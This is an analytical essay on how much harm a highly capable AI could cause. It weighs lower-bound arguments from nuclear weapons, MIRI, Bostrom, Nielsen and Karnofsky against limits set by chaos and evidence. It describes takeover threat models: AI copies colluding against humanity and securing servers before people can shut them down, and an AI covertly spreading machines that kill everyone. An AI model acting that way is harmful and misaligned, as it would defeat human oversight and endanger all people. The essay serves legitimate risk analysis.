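# How Much Harm Could a Highly Capable AI Do? The Case for a Ceiling Far Above Civilisation-Scale Damage

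## What it means to put a ceiling on harm

A ceiling on harm is the greatest damage that an agent, whether a person, an army or a machine, could cause, given stated assumptions about its abilities, its resources, the time it has and the opposition it meets. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how high this ceiling is. Some point out that human scientists managed to build nuclear weapons, and conclude that the ceiling for an AI far more capable than people is not low. Others think that shortages of material, time and cooperation would keep it much lower. Much of this disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people using the same words for different claims.

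### A ladder of harm

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts disasters by scope (how many people they affect, over how many generations) and severity (how badly they harm each person). His chart runs from the loss of one hair to the ruin of humanity's entire future. Five levels within that range are enough for thinking about ceilings.

Local disasters are at the bottom of the scale of harm, and software has already caused some. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts how autonomous trading programs lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012. The firm had to raise $400 million quickly to avoid bankruptcy.

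The next level is global catastrophe, which has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives two published definitions. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of 10 per cent of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first definition but not the second.

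Civilisation-scale damage means the destruction of the institutions and infrastructure of global society, with survivors who might rebuild. Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) can serve as a numerical threshold: the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. A large nuclear war might kill far more. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group of modellers who estimate that such a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, with smoke blocking the sun and harvests failing, and another group who expect less soot and a milder outcome.

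Even the grimmer estimate leaves close to three billion people alive, so extinction needs a separate level. Extinction means the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Its cause would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation and that collapse does not imply extinction, which they define more strictly as a world with no living humans. Even if every government and power grid were destroyed, something else would still have to kill the people who had never depended much on either.

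The highest level of harm is the loss or corruption of the long-term future. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four kinds: extinction, permanent stagnation, a future that reaches technological maturity in a dismally flawed form, and a good future that later goes to ruin. His most conservative estimate of the stakes assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which gives 10^18 years of human life, or at least 10^16 lives of ordinary length. Philosophers disagree about how to count lives that have not begun.

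The ladder ranks harms by whether people could recover from them as well as by how many die. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a world in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any say over civilisation's future. Even if nobody dies, this outcome ranks above a war that kills billions, because the survivors of the war might recover.

### What sets the height of the ceiling

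Suppose someone with a box of matches wants to burn as much of a town as possible. Physics limits the damage, since a fire can release only the energy stored in whatever burns. Below that limit, the damage depends on the available technology, the fire-setter's resources and who tries to stop the fire. If the fire brigade goes on strike, a match that would have burned one kitchen can burn the whole street, even though the person holding it is no cleverer or richer than before. Rebuilding the street in brick would lower the ceiling on harm again.

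How much harm a person with a match could do depends on the town. The ceiling on the harm an AI could do likewise depends on what physics allows, what technology exists or can be invented, what resources the AI controls, and who opposes it.

Physical law permits far more than people can currently do. The website Fourmilab, reviewing a book by the engineer Eric Drexler, divides the things people might try to do into those they have already done, those physical law rules out, and a huge remainder they could do if they worked out how and could afford it. Greater intelligence helps directly with working out how, but only indirectly with affording it. Drexler holds that physical technology evolves towards the limits set by physical law, a claim that Edge's *Drexler's Law* records as his First Law. If he is right, then over a long enough period the state of technology matters less and less, and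 physics alone sets the ceiling. But the law doesn't specify how long this takes, and an agent whose opponents can respond within weeks may not have enough time.

Resources and opposition can matter just as much, as a thought experiment by Bostrom illustrates. Real nuclear weapons require material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. People in this imagined history are no more intelligent or malicious than in ours, yet a single nihilist can destroy a city. Bostrom adds that an affordable defence could end this period of vulnerability, and that very intensive policing could keep it from ending in catastrophe. The harm one person can do in this scenario therefore changes with the available materials, defences and policing, which have little to do with that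 person.

For AI systems, the corresponding variables mostly concern deployment. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and note that a system can excel at mathematics or software engineering while having little influence outside the setting where people use it. The same model would have a much higher ceiling with control of bank accounts and factories than in a sealed laboratory. A superintelligence's ceiling also depends on whether it faces only human defenders or other machines as capable as itself.

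### No known ceiling, a very high ceiling, no ceiling

The harm an AI could do almost certainly has a ceiling, because an agent starting from Earth could reach only a limited part of the universe. Even Bostrom, whose estimates of the possible future run to more than fifty digits, treats "the absolute bounds of known physics" as real limits. Physics may turn out to be incomplete, but that is not a positive reason to believe in unlimited harm.

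"No ceiling is known" means only that nobody knows where the limit is, and it could still be quite low. Nobody has proved an upper limit on the weight of a garden snail, for example, but that is no reason to expect enormous snails.

The remaining claim, that the ceiling is very high, is the one worth arguing about, and it needs positive evidence. The usual mistake is to show that nobody knows where the ceiling is and then argue as if it were known to be high. Critics can make the opposite mistake of refuting "there is no ceiling" and concluding that the ceiling is low. A limit set by the size of the reachable universe, for example, would not protect people on Earth.

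A related mistake is to infer from the lack of a low ceiling on ability that there is no low ceiling on harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the technical side of AI risk for two decades, argues in *The Problem* that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level. Even if that is right, it does not follow that harm can rise as far as ability does, because some targets may be hard to damage however good the planner is. MIRI offers further arguments for that step, which have to be judged separately.

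### Ability, intention and probability

A ceiling on harm is the most harm an AI would be able to do, however trustworthy it is. Similarly, the pilots of an airliner are able to kill everyone on board, even if they can be trusted not to.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be motivated to take actions that wipe out humanity, and argues separately that it would be able to. Either claim could be true without the other. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively. That figure combines judgements about whether somebody will build such a system, whether its goals will conflict with human survival, whether it will act on them, and whether it will win. A reader who puts the chance at one per cent might agree entirely with MIRI about the ceiling but think that the system will probably be well behaved,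 or that nobody will build it. For the same reason, an AI system's good conduct is evidence about what it is likely to do but provides very little evidence about the worst it could do.

"Intention" is a loose word here, since the harm need not come from hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki note that badly specified objectives, human misuse and unsafe incentives inside organisations can all make a system dangerous even if it isn't hostile. MIRI compares such a system to builders, who give no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site.

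An agent's ceiling should cover the harm it could bring about fairly reliably, through its own planning, against the stated opposition. If any chance above zero counted as ability, almost everyone's ceiling would be near the top of the harm scale and the concept would be useless. A border guard's stray shot, for example, might start a war that kills billions. The required level of reliability is a choice, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the ceiling.

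### Superintelligence

The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive abilities, including science and strategy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a nearly identical definition, a system that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Both definitions describe cognitive ability and leave open what the system can do to the world.

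*Article II* of a draft treaty on AI, by contrast, defines a superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far beyond that of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition may suit a treaty meant to prohibit exactly those AI systems that are dangerous. In an argument about ceilings it would be circular, because extinction would be achievable by definition and the only open question would be whether any machine could ever meet the definition.

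MIRI gives several reasons for thinking that superintelligence in the ordinary sense is possible. Biology constrained the human brain in ways that don't apply to computers. The birth canal limited the size of the head, for example, whereas engineers can add processors. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. These reasons don't amount to proof, because switching speed is not speed of thought, and Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike science and war. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum possible intelligence.

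Many people outside MIRI take the possibility seriously. The Future of Life Institute notes that many leading AI companies have superintelligence as a stated goal, and its statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. The signatures are evidence of concern, but not of whether superintelligence is possible or how much harm it could do. Specialists remain divided on the danger, and ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that many research leaders consider extinction through AI highly unlikely.

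### The logic of lower bounds

Nobody can list everything a superintelligence might do, so writers who want to estimate the ceiling on the harm it could do tend to work out one route to harm in some detail. They present this as a lower-bound scenario, meaning that such a system could do at least that much harm.

This reasoning has a respectable history in engineering. Drexler calls it "exploratory engineering", which means working out from known physical law what devices could do before anyone has the tools to build them. His example, which Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes, is the rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could manufacture a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage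 chemical rockets could reach orbit. By 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, working alone, had shown that physical law permitted it, although, as Fourmilab notes, he had no idea how to build the engines or the fuel tanks.

The logic fits in a line. Call the ceiling C, and suppose that an agent really could bring about harms of size h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ by different routes. Then

C ≥ max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ).

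A new scenario can raise the right-hand side or leave it unchanged. No number of scenarios can establish an upper bound on C, because the agent may have a worse route that nobody has described. If a critic refutes the most severe scenario, the estimate falls to the next most severe one, but the true ceiling does not change.

This asymmetry favours people who believe in a high ceiling. MIRI relies on it when arguing that a superintelligence could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. But a scenario shows that the ceiling is at least as high as the harm it describes only if every step is feasible. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from AI to extinction needs its own argument. Ten scenarios that all rely on the same doubtful step are not much stronger evidence than one.

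A lower bound also applies only to a ceiling defined under the same assumptions. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 result correctly bounded what rockets could eventually do, but nobody could have put anything into orbit with the workshops of his day. Reaching orbit took until 1957 and the resources of a superpower.

MIRI's "minimum floor" for superintelligence is a lower bound on thinking, and does not by itself give a lower bound on harm. MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of scientific work each week. To get a lower bound on harm, we would also need to know how much of weapon-making or factory-building consists of thinking. MIRI concedes that tests and experiments are a bottleneck because they do not speed up in proportion, but replies that fast thinkers would arrange to need fewer of them, as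 the designers of space probes do. They probably would, but how many fewer is an empirical question, and the minimum harm depends on the answer.

An existence proof is an actual case that shows something is possible, without working out how to engineer it. For example, fruit fly populations can double within days, so physical things can multiply that fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts this but calls it weak evidence on its own, since nobody knows whether the analogy carries over to what an AI could build.

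Lowering an estimate of the ceiling takes another kind of argument, one that covers every route to harm, including those nobody has thought of. Conservation of energy provides one such argument. Another would be a proof that every severe route needs either some scarce material or years of slow experiments watched by people who could intervene. Such arguments are much harder to find than scenarios, and those based on physics alone tend to set limits so high that they rule out few levels of harm on the ladder.

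## The argument from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

Many arguments for a high ceiling on AI harm start from the atomic bomb. Humans began with no tools at all and eventually built weapons that can destroy a city in a moment, so it is natural to suspect that something far more capable than humans could do a good deal worse. In full, the reasoning has five steps:

1. Humans began with no technology and with limited brains.
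2. They nevertheless discovered how to make nuclear weapons, and made them.
3. Human ability is not close to the limit of possible ability.
4. More able agents find and build more powerful technologies.
5. Therefore, the harm that a far more able agent could do has no low ceiling.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations. The online essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points out that they are odd, because human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for that ability. But building the bomb took many people, along with governments, an industrial economy and thousands of years of written records, so it does not show how much intelligence can do by itself.

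Step 3 is a conjecture, though a good one. The limits that biology put on the human brain suggest that minds could be much more capable than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, adds in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He accepts that evidence limits how much any mind can learn, since one bit of information can at most halve the number of possible hypotheses. But that limit still allows a mind to learn a lot from little evidence, since twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million.

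Most of the problems are in step 4, which combines three conjectures: that technologies more destructive than any we know of are possible, that a more able agent would discover them, and that it could build and use them with the resources it had, before anyone stopped it. Even if all three are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because each new weapon could be more powerful than the last without their power ever passing some limit, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … keeps growing but never passes 1. We also need a reason to think that this limit is far above anything humans have built.

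A weaker conclusion needs neither of these conjectural steps. Humans have already built arsenals that could, on the grimmer estimates, kill over five billion people. So an AI that could do everything humanity can do, with the same resources, could do at least that much harm. The dispute is about how much more harm it could do, and whether it could get comparable resources.

### Two centuries of thought in a week

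MIRI uses the example of a small nation of scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed to argue that ability leads to technology. In one week, each scientist gets 10,000 weeks of thought, or about 192 years, which MIRI rounds to two hundred. Since the scientists never rest, a human researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would need 840 years to match the hours one of them works in that week.

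The figure of 10,000 comes from a comparison of hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, starts from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. It then supposes that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing. With a billion switches a second, the speed-up is

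10⁹ ÷ (10² × 10³) = 10⁴.

This is an estimate of what existing hardware could allow, not a measurement of any AI system. It covers the signal that passes between neurons but leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, for which scientists have no agreed figure. If this computation takes many operations and the true total is 10,000, the speed-up falls to 1,000, and an AI could do 19 years of thinking in a week. Human opponents would still struggle to keep up, so the argument does not depend on the exact number.

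The argument depends on what fast thinking achieves. MIRI treats two hundred years of thought as two hundred years of scientific progress, and compares the resulting conflict to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. But the modern army wins because it has tanks and fuel. An eleventh-century kingdom whose scholars had only worked out how to build a tank would still fight on horseback. MIRI therefore needs an extra premise, that a shortage of good ideas slows weapons development more than bottlenecks such as experiments do. Its best reply is that a fast thinker would choose projects with shorter delays, favouring very small machines because they can run experiments and build things orders of magnitude faster than human-scale ones.

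In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) accepts that clever methods could greatly speed up research. But he doubts that this would make such machines easy to invent, especially for a system that is only moderately superhuman. He writes that intelligence is not the same as power. If he is right, two hundred years of thought might yield only decades of progress, or months.

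### A lower bound at extinction

Yudkowsky goes further and describes a minimum for the harm a sufficiently capable AI could do. In the "lower-bound model" he gives in *AGI Ruin*, the AI obtains molecular machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at the same moment. He uses this example because there is fairly detailed analysis of what such machines could do, and he thinks even the cautious estimates are enough to establish his point. He does not claim that an AI would choose this method.

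Even if this scenario is far-fetched, an AI might do as much harm by another route. MIRI compares this to playing a top chess program, where a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict how. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. An AI with only an Internet connection would start with hardly any resources, while humanity would have armies, factories and control of the electricity supply.

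Yudkowsky's version also requires the premise that the machines are feasible and that an AI could get working ones before anyone stopped it. Without that premise, his case has to rest on the general expectation that a superintelligence would find some other way.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means transformative AI) objects that an AI which suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well, because it needs people to keep the power stations running. This gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone, but it does not lower the ceiling on deaths, since everyone would die whether or not the AI survived. It would limit only the harm the AI could do after human extinction. Yudkowsky, in any case, has in mind an AI that no longer relies on human infrastructure.

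### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career on ways to help people in low-income countries, thinks that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers an AI that can do more or less whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. The calculation draws on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which offers ways to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system and how much to run it. Training costs vastly more, so whoever trained the first system could reuse the same computing power to run a great many copies:

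copies running for a year ≈ computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year.

If the system arrives around 2036, several hundred million copies could be run. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The estimate is rough, but the argument would still hold if each copy cost ten times as much to run, because there would still be tens of millions of them.

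The bomb supports Karnofsky's argument better than it supports MIRI's, although Karnofsky does not rely on the example. The people who built nuclear weapons had human abilities and numbered far fewer than a hundred million. Karnofsky does not have to assume that minds can greatly exceed ours, or that worse weapons remain to be discovered.

Karnofsky's argument relies instead on coordination among AIs. He assumes for the sake of argument that they act together against humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so for another time. The ceiling he describes is therefore for a huge population of AIs acting together, and a single system that the others refuse to join would have a lower one. Kraus notes that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and that control over these agents might not need to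 be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Karnofsky replies to objections of this sort that a balance of power between companies or governments does not help if the AIs are willing to side with one another. That is true, but it repeats his assumption that the AIs would act together without supporting it.

Karnofsky has a better answer to the objection that software has no body. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. Most of us would worry even though they weren't physically here, because they could pay or persuade people on Earth to act for them and could operate machines remotely. The possibility that people would simply shut the AIs down is a harder problem for him. He accepts that if the AIs' intentions became obvious early, people could attack or shut down the few places where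 most of the servers were. His scenario therefore depends on the AIs getting servers somewhere safe before enough people noticed.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom starts from technology rather than the agent that uses it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

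On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could have told him that day how hard it would be to make a bomb. The hard part turned out to be the material. Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity.

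In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this discovery secret, but he could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, clever students would have wondered about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would then have destroyed many cities. In the optimistic version of the story, people give up electricity and glass and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

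Bostrom develops this into his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people differ enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

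If a lone nihilist could devastate civilisation with some cheap technology, an AI that could discover and use that technology could do at least as much harm. The argument needs such a technology to exist, which the thought experiment cannot show. Physics had already settled how hard nuclear bombs would be to make, though given what anyone knew in 1933, we were lucky that they turned out to be hard. Imagining that they had been easy to make is no evidence about future inventions.

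The urn metaphor can also mislead by making devastation look basically inevitable. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* makes this complaint, while acknowledging that Bostrom does not say so. If every draw had the same chance p of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in n draws would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. But p need not stay the same. If it began at 1 per cent and halved with every draw, the total chance would never exceed 2 per cent.

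Speed makes a large difference in the same formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of research at human pace has one chance in a thousand of turning up a black ball. The chance over a century is then 9.5 per cent. MIRI's scientists, if their thinking counted as research, would get through more than 1,900 years' worth in ten weeks, which gives an 85 per cent chance of a black ball. A superintelligence would draw from the urn faster, but that makes no difference if the urn contains no black balls, and nobody knows whether it does.

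### Dangerous truths

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), gives a reason to expect nasty surprises. People want AI systems that discover truths because they are enormously useful. But useful truths are often closely related to dangerous ones, so a system good at finding useful truths will also find dangerous ones. His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

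Nielsen worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and use, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody yet knows of one. If an AI found one, its obedience would offer little protection, because other people could use the recipe or build less obedient systems. He therefore thinks the power such systems confer matters more than whether they escape human control.

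*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how destructive power has grown. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen judges that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. He adds that humans, who discovered all these threats, are a very slow-moving species, and that a superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster, or more. Three dates are weak evidence of a trend, however, and unlike the nuclear arsenals, the 2026 threat is only judged to be plausible.

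Nielsen adds the premise that new knowledge will enable harm faster than it enables protection. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will continue to allow most innovation, watch for trouble, and contain it with laws, police and engineering, now with AI to help. This approach has worked well against fire. As of 2014 the United States spent over $300 billion a year on fire safety, including new materials, building codes and fire detection, which protect people from both careless and malicious fire-setters. Nielsen answers that such defences often need a whole society to act together, which takes time, and that superintelligence could shorten the time available. This is a strong argument against relying on defences that nobody has built yet, but a weaker one against relying on existing defences that work against many different threats.

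### Do worse discoveries remain?

The argument from the bomb relies on a single example of what further inquiry might turn up, which is weak evidence. A traveller who climbs from the lowlands to the top of Mount Everest would be wrong to infer that there must be a higher mountain further on, and nuclear weapons might likewise be close to the most destructive thing that anyone can build on Earth. Most inventions also add little destructive power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists nearly thirty past technological advances, from penicillin to solar power, and only two entries are weapons of mass destruction: the atomic bomb, and biological and chemical weapons. The list isn't a random sample, but most of the knowledge behind those advances did little to raise the ceiling on harm.

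Even if something worse is possible, it may never be found. Nielsen, who is no sceptic, thinks that nobody, however intelligent, will ever discover most possible technologies, because there are exponentially many ways to arrange matter and information. A recipe for ruin could exist, and a superintelligence could look for it and still not find it.

The Earth's long survival doesn't show that it would be hard to ruin on purpose, though some people take comfort from the fact that chance hasn't ruined it already. Random events produce new arrangements of matter very slowly, and Nielsen points out that even billions of years cover only an infinitesimal fraction of the possibilities. Someone who understands matter can aim directly for the dangerous arrangements. Physicists needed only a few years to get from the idea of a nuclear bomb, which chance had never produced, to a working weapon.

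To show how easily a danger can go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have hardly any experience of fire, but with an intense spark and a little oxygen they could start one hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, release more oxygen and spread across the sand. Nielsen designed the planet to make this point and has not done the detailed calculations. In 1946, physicists investigated a comparable danger on Earth. They asked whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and concluded that it would not.

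Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative to Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. One version of it is that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in Bostrom's semi-anarchic world. Many technology enthusiasts treat this as obvious, but it isn't. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology that anyone might ever develop. Nuclear weapons are a good reason not to be confident that we live in a friendly world, but they are a poor guide to whether there will be another such surprise or how bad it would be.

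### When experts said it could not be done

People who doubt that worse weapons are possible are often told that experts have been wrong about this before. Rutherford's "moonshine" is one example. Another is Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who insisted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and that his disbelief was understandable. To anyone who doesn't know the physics, it sounds absurd that bringing together two inert lumps, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Yudkowsky gives a more recent example in *AGI Ruin*. Critics used to ask him how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and he has heard this less since the AI program AlphaFold 2 appeared.

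These stories show that an expert's failure to imagine how a technology would work is weak evidence against it. But people retell them because the experts were wrong, and rarely tell stories about the physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would fail. The kind of expertise also matters. Leahy knew about conventional explosives, while Szilard, who knew nuclear physics, saw the possibility of a chain reaction years before the bomb existed. An objection based on a calculation from known physics, like the one about the atmosphere, deserves more weight than one based on an expert's sense of what is normal.

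Experts have also been wrong in both directions. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because part of the fuel they had thought inert also reacted. Szilard projected in 1950 that a small number of specially designed bombs could make the entire world uninhabitable, but Nielsen doubts they would be that destructive. This record justifies wide uncertainty about the ceiling, but not raising every estimate.

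Szilard's idea of a chain reaction was also specific enough for other physicists to check, whereas nobody can check the unknown discoveries of a future superintelligence in the same way. Nielsen himself says that arguments about superintelligence are still at the toy-model stage. He compares the present debate to the study of climate change in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-made warming because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1980s.

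## Theoretical limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even if weapons far worse than the atomic bomb are possible, an AI would have to discover, build and use them before anyone stopped it. People who expect a high ceiling on harm think greater intelligence would help with all of this, and it probably would, but there are limits to how much. Some events are unpredictable, experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, and brilliant people often lose to people with more money or more allies. Some of these limits might prevent a harm permanently, while others would only delay it.

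### Twelve bounces

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially with time. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses an idealised pinball table to show how quickly this growth makes prediction impossible. The ball glides at constant speed over a flat, frictionless board and bounces perfectly off three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from its neighbours. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

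Imagine two balls that set off in parallel, a tiny distance apart. Because the disks are curved, the balls bounce off in slightly different directions, and the gap between them widens until they reach the next disk. For disks of radius R with a distance L between them, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least k = 2L/R, which is 5 on this table. After n bounces, an initial error e₀ has grown to

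eₙ = e₀ × kⁿ.

If E is the largest error the player can tolerate, the number of bounces the player can predict is

n = ln(E/e₀) ÷ ln k.

Heninger assumes an initial position error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have struck the middle of one might miss it. A real player would do worse, since Heninger assumes no error in the ball's initial velocity.

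Better equipment helps little, because the number of predictable bounces, n, depends on the logarithm of the error. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds fewer than nine more. Quantum mechanics probably allows a good deal more precision than that for something as heavy as a pinball, although Heninger argues that it rules out going much further. But another millionfold improvement would again add fewer than nine bounces. A superintelligence might design better cameras and launchers, but it could not predict more bounces just by thinking harder, because the rules of the ball's motion are already known and simple.

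Chaos limits predictions of the weather and some brain activity, as well as pinball. Heninger and Johnson note in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that weather forecasts do worse than historical averages after about ten days. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaotic brain activity typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of somebody's brain would soon start to behave differently from the original.

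Chaos rules out scenarios in which a confined AI plans a chain of events too intricate for humans to follow, starting with a remark to its keeper and ending with factories building deadly machines. No intelligence could predict events that precisely. AI Impacts also suspects that chaos makes people harder to manipulate than some writers fear. That may be true of precise, long-term control, but much human behaviour is predictable, and con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

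### Steering without predicting

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way, since it is foolish to get into situations that require genius. People similarly deal with the weather by building roofs as well as by forecasting rain.

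A chaotic system can sometimes be controlled directly. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its swings can be chaotic, but rapid vibration forces it into a predictable upright position. The same essay argues that if chaos were common enough to stop a superintelligence from planning, it would stop humans too, yet humans have been to the Moon. A sceptic has to claim that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world and that only chaos remains, which is hard to believe while scientists keep finding more.

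The weakness of steering is that it requires constant attention. Anyone controlling the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust their plans every day as new errors grew. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that opponents who respond quickly can cancel out an intervention, even if they are less intelligent than whoever made it. An AI that had to keep intervening would also give people more chances to notice it and cut it off.

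Causing destruction usually takes less control than achieving other goals. A player has to predict roughly where a pinball will go to keep it in play for an hour, but not to smash the table. The designers of the atomic bomb succeeded without being able to predict the path of any single neutron. Chaos therefore rules out intricate plots that run for years without correction, but it does little to limit how many people an AI could kill.

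### Room at the top

Prediction also has a limit that has nothing to do with chaos. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written against Bostrom's account of superintelligence, treats skills such as hacking and manipulation as partly matters of prediction, and prediction as a matter of revising one's beliefs in the light of data. The ideal way to do this is Bayes' theorem. If H is a hypothesis and D is the data, then

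P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D).

No system, however intelligent, can improve on a probability that has been calculated correctly from the available evidence. Suppose that a disease affects 1 per cent of people, and that a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. A nurse with a calculator could work this out, and a superintelligence that knew only these figures would get the same answer. It would need further evidence, such as the result of another test, to give a better estimate.

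The theorem takes the list of hypotheses as given, but in most research, much of a scientist's skill lies in thinking of good hypotheses and choosing experiments that distinguish between them. Humans also fall far short of perfect calculation when there are millions of possibilities. So a perfect reasoner would be limited by its data, but it could learn far more from that data than we do.

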